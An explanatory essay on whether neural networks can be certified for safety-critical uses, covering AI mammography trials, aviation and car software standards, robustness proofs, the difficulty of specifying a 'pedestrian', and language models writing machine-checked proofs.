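Doctors cannot always explain their own decisions, and they have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. To test a treatment, they rely on controlled trials, which assign patients at random to the treatment or a comparison group. In a large trial the two groups will be nearly alike in everything else, so a clear difference in their health must come from the treatment. The same method can test a neural network that nobody understands.

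Berry exaggerated in January when he complained that drugs are "hyper-testés" (hyper-tested) while nothing is done for software. The American regulator had authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, in April 2018 after a study with 900 patients. In his April slides, Berry asked instead whether the software embedded in medical devices should have its own certification body.

One of the largest trials of AI in screening since then is MASAI, which randomly divided almost 106,000 Swedish women who came for a mammogram between April 2021 and December 2022 into two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a program scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. For the riskier mammograms, the radiologists could also see the program's marks.

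Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that screening with AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per thousand), compared with 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per thousand) without it. The share of false alarms was almost the same, 1.5 percent with AI and 1.4 percent without, and the radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. A better measure is the number of cancers that appear after a reassuring result and before the next screening. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that there were 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. But the team set out to show that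 AI was no more than 20 percent worse, and it succeeded.

This is strong evidence for using the program, although nobody had to explain any of its scores. The evidence applies to the program and the radiologists working together, for Swedish women, and a new version with different weights might make different mistakes. A trial of this size also provides little evidence about very rare failures, which matter most for aviation's failure-rate targets.

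Berry's example of unsafe medical software is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. One of its bugs took effect only when an operator corrected the settings within about eight seconds, so a trial with thousands of patients could easily have missed it. An analysis of the code could have found it before the machine treated anyone.

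## Can a neural network be certified to the standard Berry expects?

In April 2019 Berry contrasted cars with aviation, which has very strong legal certification. Cars contained some thirty computers and a hundred million lines of code, yet he said the law required no certification of their safety or security. He expected bugs to continue until somebody certified car software seriously.

Berry was slightly too harsh, at least about Europe. UN rules on brakes and steering, which the EU applies, already required manufacturers to explain the safety design of complex electronic controls to an independent inspector, who also checked how the car behaved when parts failed. But this was far less than an aviation authority demands.

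In his January 2019 lecture, Berry showed a Jeep Cherokee whose engine and brakes two researchers had controlled from a laptop, through the car's radio. The rules on security have changed most since then. Since July 2024, manufacturers can sell new cars in the EU only if an authority has approved how they protect the cars against such attacks and manage software updates.

The main change in safety rules concerns self-driving cars. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, lets a car steer and brake by itself on motorways if the manufacturer convinces an authority, through documents, audits and track tests, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For engine control and other ordinary software, most carmakers follow ISO 26262, a voluntary standard from 2011. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal standards, none of which prescribes how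 to develop software. Berry's complaint is out of date on security but still largely right on the safety of ordinary car software.

### What happened at Toyota

Berry's main example of the danger is Toyota. His slides from 2019 and 2022 put "89 morts" (89 dead) beside the Camry's engine control, and in 2023 he said that a software failure had killed 89 people. The number comes from complaints to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. By May 2010, people had reported 89 deaths in crashes that they attributed to sudden acceleration in Toyotas. Nobody had established the cause of each crash.

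The regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. In February 2011 NASA's engineers reported that they had found none that could explain the dangerous accelerations, but that this did not prove there was none. The regulator blamed floor mats that trapped the accelerator and pedals that stuck. It also read the data recorders of 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration, and found that in more than half of the crashes the driver had not braked.

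Michael Barr, the expert Berry quotes, came to a different conclusion and testified against Toyota in October 2013, in an Oklahoma trial about a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry. He said that one wrong bit in memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, and that several safeguards depended on the same task. He also said that Toyota had wrongly told NASA that the car's memory corrected such errors automatically. The jury found Toyota liable. Barr had to infer that the fault had probably occurred in this car, because such a fault leaves no record.

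Berry also mentions a fine of more than $2.5 billion. Toyota's 2014 settlement with the US Justice Department was for $1.2 billion, and concerned misleading statements about the mats and pedals. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Berry's, that Toyota sold cars with badly designed safety software and that experts who spent months on the code still disagreed about whether it had killed anyone. An aviation authority would have demanded evidence that the software was safe before the first sale.

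### Berry's premises

Programmers wrote Toyota's software by hand, and Berry does not seem to have said whether an authority could certify a neural network. He came closest in February 2019, when a listener, GG, wrote that it was hard to prove anything about such networks. Berry replied that people had only recently learned to specify and verify ordinary programs. Any answer for neural networks is therefore an inference from his premises.

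Berry (2015) had already stated the strictest of these premises in slides for the French research institute SystemX, where he wrote that modern systems can be safe only if engineers build them from components with guaranteed safety. He asked for real qualification procedures, and for formal methods where appropriate. A self-driving car that relies on a neural network to find pedestrians does not meet Berry's condition unless somebody can guarantee the network's safety.

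### How an authority certifies aircraft software

Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard accepted by US and European authorities. They first rate how bad a failure of the software would be, from A (it could destroy the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety). At level A, they have to meet 71 objectives. This rating can be wrong. Boeing had rated a false activation of the 737 Max's MCAS system in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and such activations led to two crashes.

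Suppose the software must sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers write this down as a requirement, refine it into more detailed ones, and then write the code:

if altitude < 500 and gear is up, sound the warning.

They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

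The engineers derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, they must run every line and also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For the landing gear warning, three tests are enough: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (no warning) and high with the gear up (no warning). If some code never runs during the tests, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

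A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proof to replace some of the tests. Airbus had already done this for part of the A380's software under the previous version of the standard. Meeting DO-178C does not justify claiming a failure rate for the software. Berry told the nuclear experts something similar.

### Where a trained network fails

A neural network easily meets parts of this standard. Once training is over and its weights are fixed, it gives the same answer for the same picture every time. It also usually performs the same number of operations for every picture, so engineers can calculate its longest reaction time more easily than for many ordinary programs. The program that multiplies the weights is short, and a team could certify it in the normal way.

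The first difficulty is writing the requirements. Cohen (2023), in *Formal verification of high-dimensional Machine Learning (ML) based systems*, gives the example of finding the runway during a landing. "Find the runway" is a clear instruction to a pilot, but nobody can refine it into rules about pixels, so labelled pictures have to take the place of detailed requirements.

A neural network also lacks traceability. No engineer can name the requirement that a particular weight serves, because training adjusted all the weights together to reduce the errors on all the pictures.

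Code coverage is misleading for a neural network, because testing it on a single picture will normally run all of its code. The program consists of a few loops that multiply and add, plus a check for whether a sum is negative. Coverage works for hand-written code because different situations run different lines. A network's response to different situations depends instead on its weights, which coverage doesn't measure.

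Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, identifies the learning phase as the main gap in existing aviation standards and adds that theoretical results on machine learning are not yet mature. Railways have the same problem. EPSF, the French rail safety authority, sets out its first thoughts on authorising learned models in *Intelligence artificielle* (2023) and admits that it has no expertise in machine learning.

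### Why more testing does not help

One might hope to skip all this and simply test the network for long enough. The usual target for a failure that would destroy an aircraft is at most one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in t hours is

e^(−t / 1,000,000,000).

To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than one per billion hours, engineers need enough failure-free hours that software failing at that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through them without a failure. That takes 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 hours, or about 3 billion, which is roughly 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and the testing would have to start again for each new version of the software.

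Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in 1993. Aviation deals with the problem by examining how people wrote the program, but a neural network lacks that evidence.

Cars have an easier target, because human drivers are much more dangerous than airliners. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it kills no more often than American drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, so such a demonstration is realistic. But the cars would first have to drive among the public for years, and Berry wants certification before that.

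### What it means to prove a network robust

Some properties of a network do have exact definitions. The best known is robustness. Ardouin, Alberti and Girard-Satabin, in *Spécification et vérification d'hyperpropriétés sur réseaux de neurones*, define it around a fixed input x. A network f is robust at x, within a distance ε, if

class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)) for every x′ with |x − x′| ≤ ε,

where |x − x′| is the largest change in any one of the input numbers. In a picture with colour values from 0 to 255, the smallest useful ε lets every value move one step up or down. A tiny colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it has 3³⁰⁷² such variants, a number with 1,466 digits. Testing them all is impossible, but a proof can cover them together.

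Abstract interpretation can do this with intervals. Take a network with two inputs and the output

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

where ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose the network answers "safe" if y is at least 0, and "danger" otherwise. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2, y is 0.4 and the answer is "safe". Is this still so if each input can change by 0.1?

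Now x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and the sum x₁ + x₂ between 1.0 and 1.4. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The smallest possible y seems to be 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the method raises an alarm.

The alarm is false. A difference of 0.6 requires x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.3, while a sum of 1.4 requires x₁ = 1.1, and x₁ cannot have both values at once. Without ReLU the formula simplifies to

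y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − 3x₂,

whose minimum is 0.9 − 3 × 0.3 = 0. The network is robust here, but plain intervals cannot prove it. Cutting both ranges in half and checking the four combinations separately only improves the bound to −0.1.

Better tools keep the formulas for as long as possible, as in the last step. This is easy when every ReLU has a positive input. If a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, the tool may have to examine both cases, and 300 such ReLUs give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Most progress in the field has come from ways to rule out many combinations at once.

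### What the tools can prove

The first well-known success concerned ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had calculated the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each had 300 units and took five numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed.

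In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with Reluplex, a solver they had built for the purpose. They proved, for example, that certain networks would never advise a turn when the other aircraft was too far away to matter. The solver disproved another property by finding an input for which a network's advice differed from the table's. Engineers could state such properties because each input had a meaning and the table gave the right answers, but a network that recognises runways has no such inputs or table.

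The tools have since become much faster. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers, in 2025, as it had in the four previous editions. The competition's problems include image classifiers with millions of weights. For many test pictures, the best tools can prove within minutes that changing each colour value by at most one step won't alter the answer. Proofs are easier when developers train the network to be verifiable, but this usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. The largest language models are still far too big for such proofs.

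A proof may also fail to describe the program that runs. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that they could fool networks that a verifier had certified as robust, because the verifier and the running program rounded numbers differently. Rounding had also caused the Patriot's clock error. Engineers can fix this by including rounding in the proof, though this takes more work.

Robustness proofs can exclude some failures, but they cannot show that a network does its job. For example, a network that calls every mole harmless is perfectly robust. A proof around one photograph of a pedestrian also doesn't cover other pedestrians, or even the same one in a raincoat, since a raincoat changes thousands of pixels by far more than one step.

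### Nobody can specify "pedestrian"

To certify a neural network, engineers would need a specification of its job. Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022) write in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* that critical embedded systems still do without learned algorithms mainly because these are hard to certify. The lack of a specification is one reason for this difficulty, and it is hard to fix because people would hardly need learning if they could write the specification.

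A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person on foot, but a car should presumably also stop for someone in a wheelchair, and not for a life-size photograph on a bus. A committee could settle such cases in words. It would then need a rule for which arrangements of pixels show a person, even one half hidden behind a van at night in the rain, and anyone who could write that rule could use it as the detector.

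In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to American accident investigators, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her previous path and had to predict it again.

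Regulators test examples instead of defining what counts as a pedestrian. Under UN Regulation 157, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who walks into its path at up to 5 km/h. Inspectors can check this with a dummy, but passing shows only that the car recognises the dummy, not that it would recognise every pedestrian.

A more promising approach is to certify the whole car instead of the network. Chiaroni, writing as head of a French government programme on certifying AI, argues for this in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* (2021). A simple program could brake whenever a distance sensor detects something solid ahead, however the network classifies it. Engineers could specify such a program and prove it correct. This would loosen Berry's 2015 condition, because an unreliable component can be tolerable when a reliable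 one can overrule it.

But this protection works only if the simple program does not brake too often. Uber's engineers had made the car wait one second before emergency braking because they feared false alarms. To tell a real obstacle from a cloud of steam or a plastic bag, the program needs some of the recognition it was supposed to do without. A simple monitor is much more convincing for an aircraft at cruising altitude, where almost anything nearby is a danger, than for a car in a city.

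### The rules for AI today

Regulators are now working out what evidence to accept in place of a specification. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for AI that assists people or works with them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. Its central idea is "learning assurance", under which developers describe the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, keep separate data for the final test and document the training. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI and took comments on it until February 2026.

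SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for AI, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The first version is meant for models that finish learning before they enter service.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Most of them do not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft. The EU has to build them into the existing rules for each industry, so EASA's work matters more for aviation than the new dates do.

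A neural network can be certified if certification means only that an authority accepts documented evidence for a stated use, and some medical networks already have been. Berry sets a higher standard for software that controls dangerous processes, which he wants to work correctly in all cases. Learning assurance gives good reasons to expect a network to work correctly in most cases. That may well be enough for a runway detector that advises a pilot who can see the runway, but it would not meet Berry's standard if the aircraft relied on the detector alone to land.

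### Opaque models that write proofs

AI may help Berry's cause more by writing proofs than by being the subject of them. In a 2023 talk, he rejected compulsory proof for all software because too few people are able to do it. He also described the kind of bug he had in mind. A financial firm's program started properly every day except Wednesday, because the programmers had reserved eight characters for the name of the day and "Wednesday" has nine. The final "y" spilled into the next place in memory, where a "y" made the system start in maintenance mode.

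Proof can rule out such memory errors, and machines can now write many of the proofs. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. The proofs for one library, written for RISC-V chips, show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

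For comparison, the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. This comparison makes the machine look somewhat better than it should, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification says, which is a much stronger result than the absence of certain errors. Even so, 123 libraries in one project is far more than Berry's few specialists could have managed.

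People can trust these proofs without understanding Claude. The yearbook for Berry's last year at the Collège summarises a seminar in which Yves Bertot explained the principle for Coq, the system behind CompCert. In Berry's account, confidence in a long proof can come only from confidence in the program at the core of the system that checks it. That program is small enough for experts to examine closely. If the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof, as it would a flawed proof written by a human.

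The checker cannot establish whether the theorem is the right one to prove. This matters little for memory errors, which are defined in much the same way for every program. For a radiotherapy machine, someone who knows the treatment still has to define a correct dose, or at least read the model's definition. This is easier than checking the proof, because the definition is usually much shorter.
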